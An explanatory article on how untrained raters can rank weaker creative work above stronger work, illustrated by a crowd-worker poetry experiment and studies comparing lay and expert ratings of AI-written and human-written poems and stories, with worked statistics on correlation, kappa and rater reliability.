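# When untrained raters rank weaker work above stronger work, and what this means for judging AI outputs

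## What does it mean for raters to invert a quality ranking?

Researchers often ask people without training in a field to score poems, stories, translations or chatbot answers. These raters invert a quality ranking when their scores run opposite to the order of quality the researchers had in mind, too consistently for chance to explain. *Human Competence in Creativity Evaluation* (Lamb, Brown and Clarke, 2015) reported a clear case in which online workers scored amateur poems above poems from a professional magazine. Such workers are lay raters, who, unlike expert raters, have no training or professional experience in the field they judge. Many lay raters are crowd workers, whom researchers hire online for small paid tasks, and AI researchers now rely on them to decide which of two machine-written texts is better.

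A program can judge some machine outputs, such as sums, by checking them against the right answer. A poem, a review or a message of sympathy has no single right answer, and automatic measures are a weak substitute for a reader. The usual ones measure how far the machine's text overlaps with a text that a person wrote, although two good poems may hardly share a line. *One Reference or Many?* (2026) therefore uses human judges. Thirty machine-learning researchers ranked four versions of computer-written peer reviews without knowing which system had produced which. Lamb (2018), in *TwitSong*, a thesis about a program that writes verse from the news, faced the same problem at the start of the project, when it was unclear how anyone would tell whether a generated poem was any good.

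Experts are hard to recruit. *Beyond New and Appropriate* (Kaufman and Baer, 2012), a review of who should judge creative work, describes the burden of asking ten qualified people to read 50, 100 or 200 short stories each. Psychologists have often used undergraduates who want course credit instead, since novices are "plentiful and cheap". *iRULER* (2026), which presents a tool for revising text with a rubric (a written set of criteria), reports the same difficulty. Rubric experts were so hard to recruit that the language model's scores were checked against human scores only on the essay task, with two English tutors.

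Researchers may choose lay raters to represent readers as well as to save money. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) had 28 trained writers compare human and AI passages, and added 131 lay judges because expert writers do not always represent readers. AI research uses the label "human evaluation" for ratings by people with different levels of expertise. Among the datasets in *Through the Judge's Eyes* (2025), crowd workers rated the stories, people with experience of summarising research papers rated the news summaries, and experts scored the translations.

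### Noise, insensitivity and inversion

Raters invert a quality ranking when they consistently score worse work above better work. For example, nearly everyone might give the better of two chatbot answers a 3 out of 5 and the worse one a 4, and new raters would keep doing the same. Inversion differs from noise, where the scores scatter high and low with no pattern, and from insensitivity, where nearly everyone gives both answers a 4 and misses a real difference.

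Noise can look like insensitivity in the averages, because scattered scores tend to average out to about the same figure for both answers. The individual scores show the difference, since noisy raters disagree with one another while insensitive raters agree that the answers are about equally good. Real raters often show some of each. Kaufman and Baer describe a study by Lee, Lee and Youn in which undergraduates rating flower designs agreed with one another less than professional designers did. Differences between the designs also produced only half as much variance in the students' scores as in the professionals'.

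Unlike noise or a tie, an inverted ranking gives researchers reason to be confident in the wrong answer. When ratings are noisy, researchers see wide margins of error and can hire more raters until the chance errors cancel out. When ratings are tied, they may wrongly decide that the two answers are equally good, but they have no reason to prefer the worse one. When ratings are inverted, the study looks like a success because the gap between the averages is clear, a statistical test rules out chance, and repeating the study gives the same winner.

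When raters invert a quality ranking, adding more raters makes the majority verdict less accurate. Suppose 101 people judge independently. If each picks the better answer 60% of the time, the majority will pick it about 98% of the time, but if each picks it only 40% of the time, the majority will pick it about 2% of the time.

Carelessness does not easily explain an inverted ranking. Lamb and colleagues point out that inattentive crowd workers might give every poem the same score, or random scores, and neither would consistently put one group of poems above another. Hurried raters who score by some surface feature could still invert the ranking. An inversion therefore shows that the raters responded to something in the works, though they may not have read them carefully.

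The Spearman correlation is a common measure of how closely two rankings agree. It runs from +1 (the same order) through 0 (no relation) to -1 (exactly the opposite order). If a researcher intends four poems to rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and lay raters rank them 4, 3, 1, 2, the correlation is -0.8.

| Poem | Intended rank | Lay rank | Difference | Difference squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | -3 | 9 |
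| B | 2 | 3 | -1 | 1 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| D | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 18. For n works without ties, the correlation is 1 - 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n × (n² - 1)). With four poems, that gives 1 - 6 × 18 / (4 × 15) = -0.8.

A correlation of -0.8 on four poems can't establish an inversion, because 4 of the 24 possible orders give -0.8 or lower. Someone who shuffled the poems blindly would get a correlation that low one time in six. A claim of inversion therefore needs a reliable tendency to rank weaker work above stronger work, over many works or many raters. A small positive correlation means that lay raters track the intended order badly, not that they invert it.

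### The reference ranking

The sign of the -0.8 depends on the column of intended ranks. If that column were reversed, the same lay scores would give +0.8. A study's reference ranking is the order of quality it treats as correct, and a claim that raters inverted that order can be no more certain than the reference ranking itself.

Researchers obtain a quality ranking in several ways. Lamb and colleagues used the place of publication, assuming that poems in professional venues are more creative than poems by novices. They conceded that this was debatable, since editors have tastes and biases. *iRULER* averaged two tutors' scores and treated the result as the "ground truth" for each essay.

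Part of the case for trusting experts is that everyone else already does. Kaufman and Baer note that prize committees and science-fair judges evaluate work outside the laboratory, and that only another expert can overrule an expert. They grant that a field's standards change over time, but the harder problem is that experts working at the same time can disagree. In Hickey's study of children's musical compositions, which Kaufman and Baer recount, three composers agreed so little that their ratings were unusable, although music theorists and three kinds of teacher agreed with each other. When artists and psychologists rated the same children's collages for the psychologist Teresa Amabile, the two groups' scores correlated at only 0.44. Kaufman and Baer add that a jury of celebrated poets might be a poor choice for judging fourth-graders' verse.

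Random error in the reference ranking is less serious than a preference that the experts share. Random error tends to pull the correlation towards zero, so it may hide an inversion but is unlikely to create one. But if experts reward difficulty and the public rewards clarity, the two groups may rank work in opposite orders without either making a mistake. Every report of inversion combines a measurement (lay raters put X above Y) with a judgement (Y is better), and people who accept the measurement still dispute whose standard should count. Kaufman and Baer see nothing wrong with using lay judges to learn how lay people judge.

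A study can also do without a ground truth. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, had experts, crowd workers and language models rate 200 conversations in which one person offers support to another. Their benchmark was how much the experts agreed with each other.

### Agreement between raters

A plain percentage is a poor measure of agreement. Raters who do not know the answer and merely guess will sometimes coincide, as the statistician Jacob Cohen pointed out; McHugh (2012), in *Interrater reliability*, gives this as the background to Cohen's remedy, the kappa statistic. To calculate kappa, a researcher subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce, then divides by the most that could remain:

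kappa = (observed agreement - chance agreement) / (1 - chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, about 0 for guessing, and negative when raters agree less often than guessers would. Suppose two raters sort 100 answers into good and bad, and agree on 80 of them. If each rater calls half the answers good, they would agree on 50 by chance, and kappa is (0.80 - 0.50)/(1 - 0.50) = 0.6. If each calls 90 of the answers good, they would agree on 82 by chance, and the same 80 per cent agreement gives a kappa of (0.80 - 0.82)/(1 - 0.82), or about -0.11.

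Researchers measure agreement on a scale with several steps using a weighted kappa, which gives part credit for near misses. Kumar and colleagues found a median weighted kappa of 0.58 between their experts, with values from 0.11 to 0.84 across questions. Whether 0.58 is good depends partly on convention. The usual bands class it as "moderate", but Kumar and colleagues call it substantial and admit that the bands are arbitrary. *One Reference or Many?* applies the same bands to another measure of agreement and calls them heuristic.

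None of these figures shows that the raters are right. *Concordance Analysis* (2011), a tutorial in a medical journal, states that it covers how closely raters agree, not whether their ratings are correct. The usual account of kappa can obscure this distinction. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet’s Chance Agreement Model* divides agreements into those that arise by chance and those "due to knowledge" in its derivation. But agreement beyond chance may reflect only a shared blind spot. For example, two raters will agree well beyond chance if they both mark down any poem they cannot follow at first reading.

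Psychologists keep the two ideas apart under the names reliability and validity. Reliability is consistency, which here means agreement between raters. Validity is whether a procedure measures what its users take it to measure. Hennessey, Amabile and Mueller (2011), in *Consensual Assessment*, give a formula for the reliability of a group's combined score, where n is the number of raters and r is the average correlation between pairs of them:

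reliability = nr / (1 + (n - 1)r)

Researchers usually accept a reliability of 0.70 or higher, and a large enough group can reach that even when individual raters barely agree with each other. Kaufman, Baer and their co-workers had 106 college students and a panel of poetry experts rate the creativity of the same poems. Random groups of ten students reached a reliability of only 0.58, which by the Spearman-Brown formula implies a correlation of about 0.12 between any two students. For all 106 students, the formula gives a reliability of about 0.94, which matches what the researchers found. The students' combined ratings were therefore highly reliable, but they correlated at only 0.22 with the experts' ratings.

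For short stories, a group of the same size reached almost the same reliability, 0.93, and correlated with the experts at 0.71. The reliability figures were too similar to show which set of lay scores better matched expert opinion. The correlation of 0.22 for poetry is weakly positive, so these students did not invert the experts' order, but they could just as easily have reached a reliability of 0.94 if they had.

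### Expert consensus or set criteria

Researchers who want a judgement of quality must also decide what to ask raters. In the Consensual Assessment Technique (CAT), which Amabile developed from the late 1970s, experts rate the creativity of a set of works. Under the rules set out by Hennessey and colleagues, judges must know the field, work alone and use their own understanding of creativity, with no training or definition from the researcher. Judges compare the works with each other, not with the masterpieces of the field, and each sees them in a different random order. On a new kind of task, they also score technical quality and, where it fits, aesthetic appeal, so that the researcher can check whether "creative" means more to them than "well made" or "I like it".

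The Consensual Assessment Technique (CAT) defines a work as creative to the extent that appropriate observers independently agree that it is. Agreement among raters therefore establishes validity only if the raters are appropriate. Hennessey and colleagues interpret "appropriate" fairly loosely. They report that children and adults of many backgrounds have given highly reliable ratings of paper collages, though physics would need a narrower panel. Kaufman and Baer are stricter about using recognised experts, and argue that expert opinion should prevail wherever experts and non-experts differ. Many researchers call the CAT the gold standard for measuring creativity, but Cseh and Jeffries examine that reputation critically in *A scattered CAT*.

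The alternative is to use structured criteria, where raters score named qualities, such as novelty or skill, one by one. AI researchers often use them. In one dataset from *Through the Judge's Eyes*, trained raters scored chatbot responses on five separate qualities. The four schemes that Kumar and colleagues compared contain 21 questions in total, such as how far a supporter validated a partner's emotions. Such criteria can reduce disagreement among raters when they name something visible in the text. The experts agreed well (a median kappa of 0.76) on whether a reply tried to explore the other person's experiences, but poorly (0.29) on whether it communicated an understanding of those experiences.

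The CAT forbids such lists. Kaufman and Baer argue that experts who follow a rubric written by outsiders are no longer using their expertise. But a rubric is attractive to a researcher who cannot afford experts, because perhaps anybody can apply a written standard. By 2015, researchers in computational creativity, the study of programs that produce creative work, regularly used several sets of criteria. According to Lamb and colleagues, they had very rarely validated any of them on work by humans.

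## What happened when untrained raters scored poems against set criteria?

Lamb, Brown and Clarke ran their experiment to fill that gap. They reasoned that if researchers already know which human poems are better, a sound set of criteria should give those poems higher scores. They tested four sets of criteria from computational creativity, hoping to learn which best separated good poems from bad. Their paper appeared in *Proceedings of the Sixth International Conference on Computational Creativity* (2015), edited by Toivonen, Colton and colleagues.

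An earlier study gave some reason to expect that lay raters would cope. In a 1997 test of JAPE, a program that writes riddles, Binsted, Pain and Ritchie asked children whether each text was a joke and how funny it was. The children rated human jokes above texts that were not jokes, with JAPE's riddles somewhere in between. College students later gave broadly the same answers, though they often disagreed about which jokes were funny. But telling a joke from a non-joke is presumably easier than telling a good poem from a poor one.

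### The poems

Lamb and colleagues collected three groups of 30 poems, which they labelled Good, Medium and Bad. All 90 were contemporary poems in English, 5 to 20 lines long, and no poet appeared in more than one group.

The Good poems came from *Poetry*, a long-established professional magazine. The researchers took every poem from November 2013 to April 2014 that met their rules, except a few with complicated layouts and two whose content made them uncomfortable. Lamb later explained that they left out poems with highly graphic sexual or violent themes, including one from the Medium group, for ethical reasons. With more than 90 poems in total, leaving out these three can't have changed the result much. Lamb prints "Flying Lesson" by Dolores Hayden, which turns the Latin names of clouds into advice for a pilot, as an example of the Good group.

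For the Medium group, the researchers took two poems from each of 15 small online magazines that pay $5 to $10 a poem. Some of them specialise in a genre or subject. In Lamb's example, stars dream of being planets.

The Bad poems came from the newcomers' section of an online forum where people post poems for criticism. The researchers excluded any poem that a moderator had praised. Most of the remaining poets had been advised to read introductory articles, and one moderator called a poem "dreadfully bad beginner's doggerel". Lamb's example is "On Dieing", eight lines in which the speaker is curious about heaven and hell but in no hurry to get there.

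The workers also saw six texts that were plainly not poems, three from business news and three from sports news.

### The workers and their questionnaires

Lamb and colleagues hired US workers through Crowdflower, a website for small paid tasks. Each worker saw six texts at a time, drawn from any of the groups, and rated them on one of the four questionnaires. Each text received 20 responses on each questionnaire.

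That comes to 7,680 responses, or 1,280 batches of six. Lamb's thesis describes these as 1,280 participants, but according to the 2015 paper each worker could rate up to 36 texts per questionnaire, so there were probably fewer people. If every worker had rated the maximum, 54 people could have provided all the responses to one questionnaire. If the pool was small, the 20 responses per poem represent fewer tastes than the total suggests, which makes it harder to generalise to lay readers.

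The four questionnaires covered nine criteria. Graeme Ritchie's model uses Typicality and Quality, because Ritchie thinks a program must produce something recognisable as a poem before its originality matters. Alison Pease and colleagues proposed Novelty and Value. Simon Colton's "creative tripod" consists of Skill, Imagination and Appreciation. The IDEA model, by Colton, Pease and Charnley, measures how much an ideal audience likes a work (Wellbeing) and how much thought they will give it (Cognitive Effort).

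None of these models came with a ready-made questionnaire, so Lamb and colleagues wrote their own. They gave each criterion one favourable statement and one unfavourable statement, here in paraphrase:

| Model | Criterion | Favourable statement | Unfavourable statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ritchie | Typicality | It resembles poems I know | It is not a poem |
| Ritchie | Quality | It is high quality | It is not very good |
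| Pease | Novelty | It is unlike poems I know | It is clichéd |
| Pease | Value | Same as Quality | Same as Quality |
| Colton | Skill | The author writes poetry with ease | The author writes poetry badly |
| Colton | Imagination | The author is imaginative | The author adds nothing new |
| Colton | Appreciation | The author understands poetry | The author knows nothing about poetry |
| IDEA | Wellbeing | I like it | It makes me unhappy |
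| IDEA | Cognitive Effort | I would spend time on it | It is not worth the bother |

The workers saw only the statements, not the names of the criteria. Their two answers for each criterion were combined into a score from -4 to +4. A worker who strongly agreed that a poem was high quality and strongly disagreed that it was not very good gave it +4 for Quality.

The researchers acknowledged that turning abstract ideas into statements could introduce errors. For example, a reader may admire a sad poem but give it a lower Wellbeing score because it made them unhappy.

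### The scores

The workers preferred the beginners' poems on most criteria. The table gives the average scores from Lamb and colleagues. The last column gives the Spearman correlation between the workers' scores and the three tiers of venue. It comes from a later study in which language models judged the same 90 poems, *Can Large Language Models Outperform Non-Experts in Poetry Evaluation?* (Sawicki, Grześ and colleagues, 2025).

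| Criterion | *Poetry* (Good) | Small magazines (Medium) | Beginners (Bad) | F | Correlation with venue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typicality | 0.20 | 0.41 | 1.23 | 10.6 | -0.37 |
| Quality | 0.23 | 0.67 | 1.40 | 10.2 | -0.33 |
| Wellbeing | 0.78 | 1.14 | 1.54 | 13.9 | -0.45 |
| Cognitive Effort | 0.60 | 0.94 | 1.46 | 14.9 | -0.45 |
| Appreciation | 0.67 | 1.11 | 1.68 | 8.3 | -0.33 |
| Skill | 0.44 | 0.84 | 1.40 | 7.4 | -0.35 |
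| Novelty | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 9.8 | +0.38 |
| Imagination | 0.75 | 1.16 | 1.07 | 2.3 (not significant) | -0.12 |
| Value | 0.17 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 3.6 (not significant) | -0.20 |

F compares the differences between the three groups' averages with the differences among poems within each group. A large F is unlikely to arise by chance alone. Running nine tests makes at least one chance result more likely, so the researchers applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by nine. With 30 poems in each group, F then has to exceed about 5.5 to count as significant.

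Seven criteria passed, and the beginners ranked highest on six of them. The workers contradicted the reference ranking on three of those six: Quality, Skill and Appreciation. On these, they judged the poem or the poet, and the beginners led by about a point each time. The other three results aren't necessarily mistakes. The high Typicality score may be accurate, since poems in *Poetry* may well be less like the verse most people have read. Wellbeing and Cognitive Effort are reports of the workers' own taste and patience, which they can hardly be wrong about.

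A one-point lead is modest on a scale that spans eight points. Every average in the table is above zero, so on balance the workers mildly approved of the professional poems too, though less than they approved of the beginners' poems.

The correlation for Quality is -0.33, which is reliably negative (p is about 0.001) but far from -1. Squaring it gives 0.11, so the venue accounts for about a ninth of the variation in how the workers ranked the poems for Quality. Many professional poems must still have ranked above many beginners' poems. The 2015 paper did not include these correlations, but Daniel Brown co-wrote both papers, and the same seven criteria pass the corrected threshold in each. This agreement checks the arithmetic but does not replicate the result, because both analyses use the same responses.

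Novelty was the only criterion on which the workers ranked the poems in the order the researchers had expected, rating the professional poems more original and less clichéd. Sawicki and colleagues call it the best result from the human raters for this reason. Nobody predicted beforehand that Novelty would be the one criterion to work, so it is too early to conclude that lay raters can pick out good poems when asked about novelty. Lamb and colleagues also doubt that the workers meant "novel" as praise, and suspect they meant something closer to "hard to understand".

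On Imagination, the small magazines scored highest and the three groups were too close to separate.

#### The middle group

The table doesn't show a clean reversal of all three tiers, even though six of its rows rise steadily from left to right and pass the test. In the 2015 paper, the small-magazine poems never differed significantly from those in *Poetry*, and they differed from the beginners' poems only on Typicality, Novelty and Cognitive Effort.

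Lamb's thesis reports these results inconsistently. It first states that, on most criteria, the beginners' poems scored significantly higher than the small-magazine poems, which scored significantly higher than the professional ones. Further down the same page, a follow-up test (Tukey's method, which compares the groups two at a time) shows a significant difference only between the beginners and the professionals. The secure finding is therefore that the workers rated the beginners' poems above the professional ones. They had no reliable preference between the professional poems, which came from famous magazines, and those from small magazines that pay $5.

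#### Quality and Value

Quality and Value used the same two statements about the same poems. The researchers kept them separate to treat each model as a whole, which also gave them a small replication of their own experiment.

It partly succeeded. The order of the groups was the same, but the beginners' lead shrank from 1.17 points to 0.55. An F of 3.6 corresponds to a p-value of about 0.03, which is significant at the usual 5% level but not at the corrected threshold. Nearly all of the change came from the beginners, whose average fell from 1.40 to 0.72, while the professionals' average barely changed.

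Chance could explain this, since different workers may have filled in the two questionnaires. The surrounding statements might also have had an effect, because workers who scored Value also had to say whether each poem was clichéd, and after a few poems they may have started marking the beginners down for clichés. The design can't separate these explanations. Either way, the Quality figures alone show an inversion twice as large as the one found with the same wording elsewhere in the study. Averaging the two gives a lead of 0.86, which is probably a better estimate than either.

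### Were the workers paying attention?

Lamb and colleagues argued that carelessness would not consistently favour one group of poems. They also added test questions and offered bonuses to encourage attention, and the overall pattern stayed the same.

The questionnaires also offer some protection against careless answers. A worker who clicked "strongly agree" for every item would agree both that a poem was high quality and that it was not very good, and the two answers would cancel to zero. The workers who scored Novelty gave the beginners lower marks for it, which rules out a general habit of giving the beginners higher marks.

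The six news snippets could have provided a more direct check on the workers' ratings. If the workers had rated a paragraph of business news as a fine and typical poem, there would be little reason to trust their other answers. Lamb and colleagues mention the snippets when they discuss Typicality but give no average scores for them.

The workers could still have skimmed the poems. A worker can see at a glance that "On Dieing" rhymes and "Flying Lesson" doesn't, and could answer most of the statements on that basis. Workers might not have the same preference after a slow second reading.

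### The second experiment, with children's poems

Lamb and colleagues suspected that the professional poems had lost because they were hard to follow. To test this, they repeated the experiment with poems written for children, which should be easy to understand even when the poet is highly skilled.

Ten professional poems, by poets such as Shel Silverstein and Kenn Nesbitt, came from the children's section of the Poetry Foundation's website, and ten amateur poems came from a forum called Family Friend Poems. The workers answered the same four questionnaires.

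| Criterion | Professional | Amateur |
|---|---|---|
| Typicality | 1.46 | 1.25 |
| Quality | 0.77 | 0.08 |
| Wellbeing | 1.61 | 1.30 |
| Cognitive Effort | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| Imagination | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Appreciation | 1.50 | 1.12 |
| Skill | 1.20 | 0.84 |
| Novelty | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| Value | 0.34 | 0.11 |

The professionals' poems now scored higher on every criterion except Novelty, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Lamb and colleagues concluded that using easier poems had stopped the raters from preferring bad poetry but had not made them prefer good poetry. In the terms used earlier, the raters went from inversion to insensitivity.

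The data support the first half of that conclusion fairly well. The paper labels its test results for this experiment t, but the values get smaller as the gaps get larger, so they look like p-values. If so, the p-value for Quality is 0.13, and with ten poems on each side, the professionals' true lead could plausibly be anywhere from about -0.2 to +1.6 points. The equivalent figure for adult poems was -1.17, well outside that range. For Skill, the plausible range is about -0.5 to +1.2, compared with -0.96 for adult poems. An inversion as large as the one for adult poems is therefore unlikely to have gone undetected in the children's data.

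The second half is much weaker. The range reaches +1.6, so the workers could have preferred professional children's poems even more strongly than they preferred beginners' adult poems. The researchers used a power analysis to estimate how much data they would have needed to detect an effect, and the answer was hundreds of poems. They took this as a sign that the small sample was not the only problem. But if they based the estimate on the gaps they had just measured, as seems likely, it is uncertain too, because those gaps came from a sample of ten. It is still unclear whether these workers could tell good children's poems from bad ones.

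Scores on most of the criteria rise and fall together, so the professionals' leads on eight of the nine are not eight separate pieces of evidence in their favor.

Besides difficulty, the two experiments differed in how the researchers selected the amateur poems. In the first, they removed any beginner's poem that a moderator had praised. They applied no such filter to the children's poems, because people on the second forum praised nearly everything, including poems with large mistakes in metre and rhyme. The amateur children's poems may therefore have been less uniformly weak. They may also have been no easier to read than the professional ones. Lamb's professional example, by Nesbitt, is a plain list of presents that ends with a joke about Santa Claus forgetting them all. The amateur example, "Ruby's Dream", jumps from a dollar looking for change to a dragon without fire and a lost doughnut.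 If these examples are representative, the workers may have favoured the clearer poems in both experiments.

Difficulty may not fully explain the scores. The workers gave the professional children's poems 0.77 for Quality, well below the 1.40 that beginners' poems for adults had received in another experiment, yet a poem by Silverstein is surely at least as easy to read as a beginner's poem about death. Perhaps the workers regarded children's verse as slight, or perhaps their scores depended on the other poems in the batch. The comparison is only suggestive because the experiments were separate.

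### Did the nine criteria measure nine things?

The workers don't seem to have judged the nine qualities separately. When Lamb and colleagues combined the data from both experiments, every criterion except Novelty had correlations of 0.65 to 0.99 with the others. The correlation between Skill and Appreciation was 0.99, so a poem's score on one almost perfectly predicted its score on the other.

The researchers thought that the workers might not be distinguishing between the ideas, at least with these statements. A reviewer of their paper suggested, more charitably, that all the criteria measure some part of creativity, so ratings on them should rise and fall together. Lamb later suggested that workers might first decide which poem they like, then reason that it must also be more skilful and more typical.

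The correlations between different questionnaires are more informative than the 0.99 between Skill and Appreciation. The same worker scored Skill and Appreciation at the same time, so a single general impression could produce the 0.99. Ratings for different questionnaires were collected separately, but their correlations were also high. Poems that scored well for Skill on Colton's questionnaire also tended to score well for Cognitive Effort on the IDEA questionnaire. The workers' general impression of a poem was therefore fairly stable, which is further evidence that the scores were not noise. It also means that the six inverted criteria are closer to one finding than to six separate ones.

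Novelty was again the exception, with no significant relationship to any other criterion. Its correlation with Typicality was -0.05, although a poem unlike other poems would seem likely to score low for resembling them. This may be partly because the unfavourable statement for Typicality was that the text was not a poem, which a reader can reject as firmly for a strange poem as for a familiar one.

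The researchers also looked for a Wundt curve, a hypothesised pattern in which people prefer moderately novel work to very familiar or very strange work, but found none. Workers thought better of a poem the more typical it seemed, with no point at which extra familiarity stopped helping. Lamb cautions that experts might separate the criteria better, and that it would be premature to generalise from these workers.

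### Does the venue show which poems are better?

Sawicki and colleagues defend using venue as the reference ranking by comparing poetry to computer science, where people generally expect papers in prestigious journals to be good, papers at mid-level conferences to be middling and papers without peer review to be poor. They accept that poetry is subjective but consider venue a reasonable guide. They also note that venue doesn't rank poems within a tier, so the reference ranking has only three levels for 90 poems.

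The comparison is most reliable between the top and bottom tiers, because experienced readers had judged both. Editors chose the poems in *Poetry*, and forum moderators had either criticised the beginners' poems or found nothing to praise. The comparison is less reliable in the middle, where editors of small magazines with particular subjects may want something different from what *Poetry*'s editors want. The workers may have failed to separate the top two tiers because they missed a real difference, or because there wasn't much of one to find.

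No expert rated the 90 poems, which is the study's main gap. Lamb and colleagues thought it would be absurd, from an expert's point of view, to call the amateur poems better, and few editors would disagree. But the editors and moderators knew where each poem had come from and never judged the two groups side by side. If twenty poets had read all 90 without names or venues and responded to the same statements, the results would have shown how much experts and lay raters disagreed on each criterion.

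Having experts rate the poems would also have shown how far they agreed with each other, which can't be assumed. In a later study for the same thesis, Lamb asked seven graduate students of experimental digital media to rate the creativity of 30 poems that people had made with computers. Their agreement was better than chance but weak, with an intraclass correlation of 0.18 (where 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed well about the best and worst poems but poorly about the many in between. Those poems were odder than anything in the 2015 study, and the students were not established experts, so a panel of poets might have agreed much better about the contrast between *Poetry* and the beginners' forum.

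## Do lay readers and experts rank AI and human writing in opposite orders?

Lay readers and experts sometimes rank AI and human writing in opposite orders. In two studies where both groups judged the same kind of text, lay readers tended to prefer stories and passages that AI models wrote from a prompt, while trained readers tended to prefer the human work. When one of the teams gave a model extra training on a single author's books, both groups preferred the AI text.

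The 2015 poetry experiment based its reference ranking on where the poems had appeared. A comparison of AI and human writing needs a different basis, because a text isn't better just because a person wrote it. The reference ranking should put the human text first only if experts who don't know who wrote each text also put it first. The best-known study of AI poetry has no such expert judgements and relies on the poets' fame instead.

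### AI poems and famous poets

In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery (2024) compared poems by ten poets, from Chaucer and Shakespeare to Sylvia Plath and the contemporary poet Dorothea Lasky, with ChatGPT's imitations of them. The computer scientist Ernest Davis (2024) explains in a critique, *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, that the researchers asked ChatGPT 3.5 for a short poem in each poet's style and kept the first five, regardless of quality. They added five of each poet's less famous poems, for a total of 50 AI poems and 50 human ones.

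In the rating experiment, 696 people scored poems for 14 qualities, including beauty, rhythm and originality, according to the publisher's press release, *人工知能:AIが生成した詩は人間が書いた詩よりも好まれる* (Nature Asia, 2024). Each person read ten poems, five of them by ChatGPT. One group was told nothing about who wrote the poems and rated the AI poems more favourably than the human ones. The University of Virginia's *Do You Prefer AI Poems or Poets?* reports that readers found the AI poems more inspiring, meaningful, moving and profound. Porter and Machery say the preference held "across all metrics".

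A preference for AI doesn't explain these ratings. The researchers told a second group of readers that a person had written the poems and a third group that AI had. The group told that AI wrote the poems rated them lower on 13 of the 14 qualities, whoever the real author was. The readers who preferred the AI poems hadn't been told that AI wrote them, and telling them would probably have lowered their ratings.

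In a separate experiment, 1,634 people read ten poems and guessed which ones a named poet had written. They did slightly worse than chance, and the five poems they least often credited to a human were all by real poets. Porter and Machery suggest that participants found the AI poems easier to understand and, because they expected to like human poetry more, took their enjoyment as a sign of a human author. Their mistakes about authorship don't show that the other group was wrong about which poems were better.

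Most people in the guessing experiment knew little about poetry. About 90% read it a few times a year or less, and two-thirds were not at all familiar with the poet whose work they judged. The more experienced readers guessed no better than the rest, but they weren't a panel of poets or critics, and Porter and Machery had no such panel rate the 100 poems. The study is good evidence that lay readers reversed the order that literary reputation suggests, but it doesn't show how experts would have ranked the same poems without knowing who wrote them.

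Davis, an informed reader, read the whole collection and found hardly an original thought or phrase in the AI poems, but he knew which poems were which. His analysis of their form is easier to check. He left out one AI poem that copied the opening of *The Canterbury Tales*. Of the other 49, 42 used four-line stanzas, and all but six followed very simple rhyme schemes. A rule based on these patterns correctly classifies about 88% of the AI poems and 88% of the human ones. Readers who had first seen a few labelled examples could probably have told the two apart easily.

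The selection of human poems was also hard for casual readers. Four of the five Chaucer poems were in the original Middle English. Four poems are too few to explain a preference across 100, but Davis thinks the choice of poets mattered more generally, since few of them wrote for a mass audience. He suggests that Rudyard Kipling, Robert Frost or Dorothy Parker might have done better against ChatGPT. The 2015 experiment partly supports this idea, since its workers stopped preferring amateur poems when the professional poems were for children.

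Fame is also a weak substitute for a blind expert verdict, because experts may be influenced by the names too. Davis recalls an experiment from the 1920s in which the critic I. A. Richards gave students thirteen poems without saying who wrote them. According to George Orwell's account, which Davis quotes, the students praised a piece of bombast by Alfred Noyes and were cold towards a sonnet by John Donne, who was then at the height of his reputation. Orwell gives examples but no counts, so his account doesn't show how common such judgements were. It is still a reason to want expert ratings of the actual poems with the names removed.

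### Two groups of raters, one set of stories

*Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models*, by Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas, collected ratings from both lay readers and experts and found that the two groups ranked the writing in nearly opposite orders. The researchers asked 60 people and 60 language models to write stories of up to five sentences. Each story had to include three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send", while avoiding the obvious plot. The human writers were ordinary UK residents recruited through Prolific, a website for paid studies. The researchers used four sets of words and had 431 stories after removing those that were too long or too short.

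Two expert raters scored every story without being told who had written it. A separate group of 96 lay raters from Prolific scored 273 of the stories, with five ratings per story. The table gives the average scores on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Quality | Experts: human stories | Experts: AI stories | Lay raters: human stories | Lay raters: AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.58 | 2.33 | 2.45 | 3.65 |
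| Originality | 3.96 | 2.70 | 2.48 | 3.47 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 1.68 | 2.21 | 2.96 |
| Effectiveness | 3.87 | 2.17 | 2.70 | 3.33 |

The experts rated the human stories 1.25 points higher for creativity, while the lay raters rated the AI stories about 1.2 points higher. Given the spread of scores, and assuming they follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen AI story would outscore a randomly chosen human story about 86% of the time on the lay raters' scores and about 10% of the time on the experts'. A single lay rater would be less consistent, because each lay score is the median of five people's ratings.

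If the experts' order is the reference ranking, this inversion is much stronger than the one in the 2015 experiment. It is also surprising, because the experts preferred five-sentence stories by members of the public, not professional literature.

But in an earlier study of the same task, lay raters did not favour the AI stories. According to Ismayilzada and colleagues, Orwig and colleagues (2024) found that non-experts rated very short stories by humans and by GPT-3 or GPT-4 as about equally creative.

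#### How expert were the experts?

Only two people produced the ranking that the lay raters reversed. Both were psychology graduate students with experience of creative writing, and Ismayilzada and colleagues call such raters "quasi-experts". The two agreed well with each other, with intraclass correlations of 0.62 to 0.90 across the questions, compared with 0.43 to 0.71 for the lay raters. But two students from one discipline could easily share a taste that novelists or editors wouldn't.

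Each expert read all 431 stories, whereas the average lay rater read about 14 (273 stories times five ratings, divided by 96 people). The AI stories were repetitive as a group. The phrase "in the heart of the" turned up 33 times in them, while the human writers' most frequent five-word phrases turned up only twice each. Someone who had read hundreds of the stories would notice the repetition, but a lay rater who had read 14 might find the phrase fresh. Part of the gap between the groups may therefore come from how many stories they read, not from their training. Giving some lay raters the full set would have tested this.

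Both groups could also usually tell whether a person or an AI had written a story. When asked, the experts were right 94% of the time and the lay raters 81% of the time. A dislike of AI writing could therefore have lowered the experts' scores for the AI stories, but it can't explain why the lay raters rated those stories more creative.

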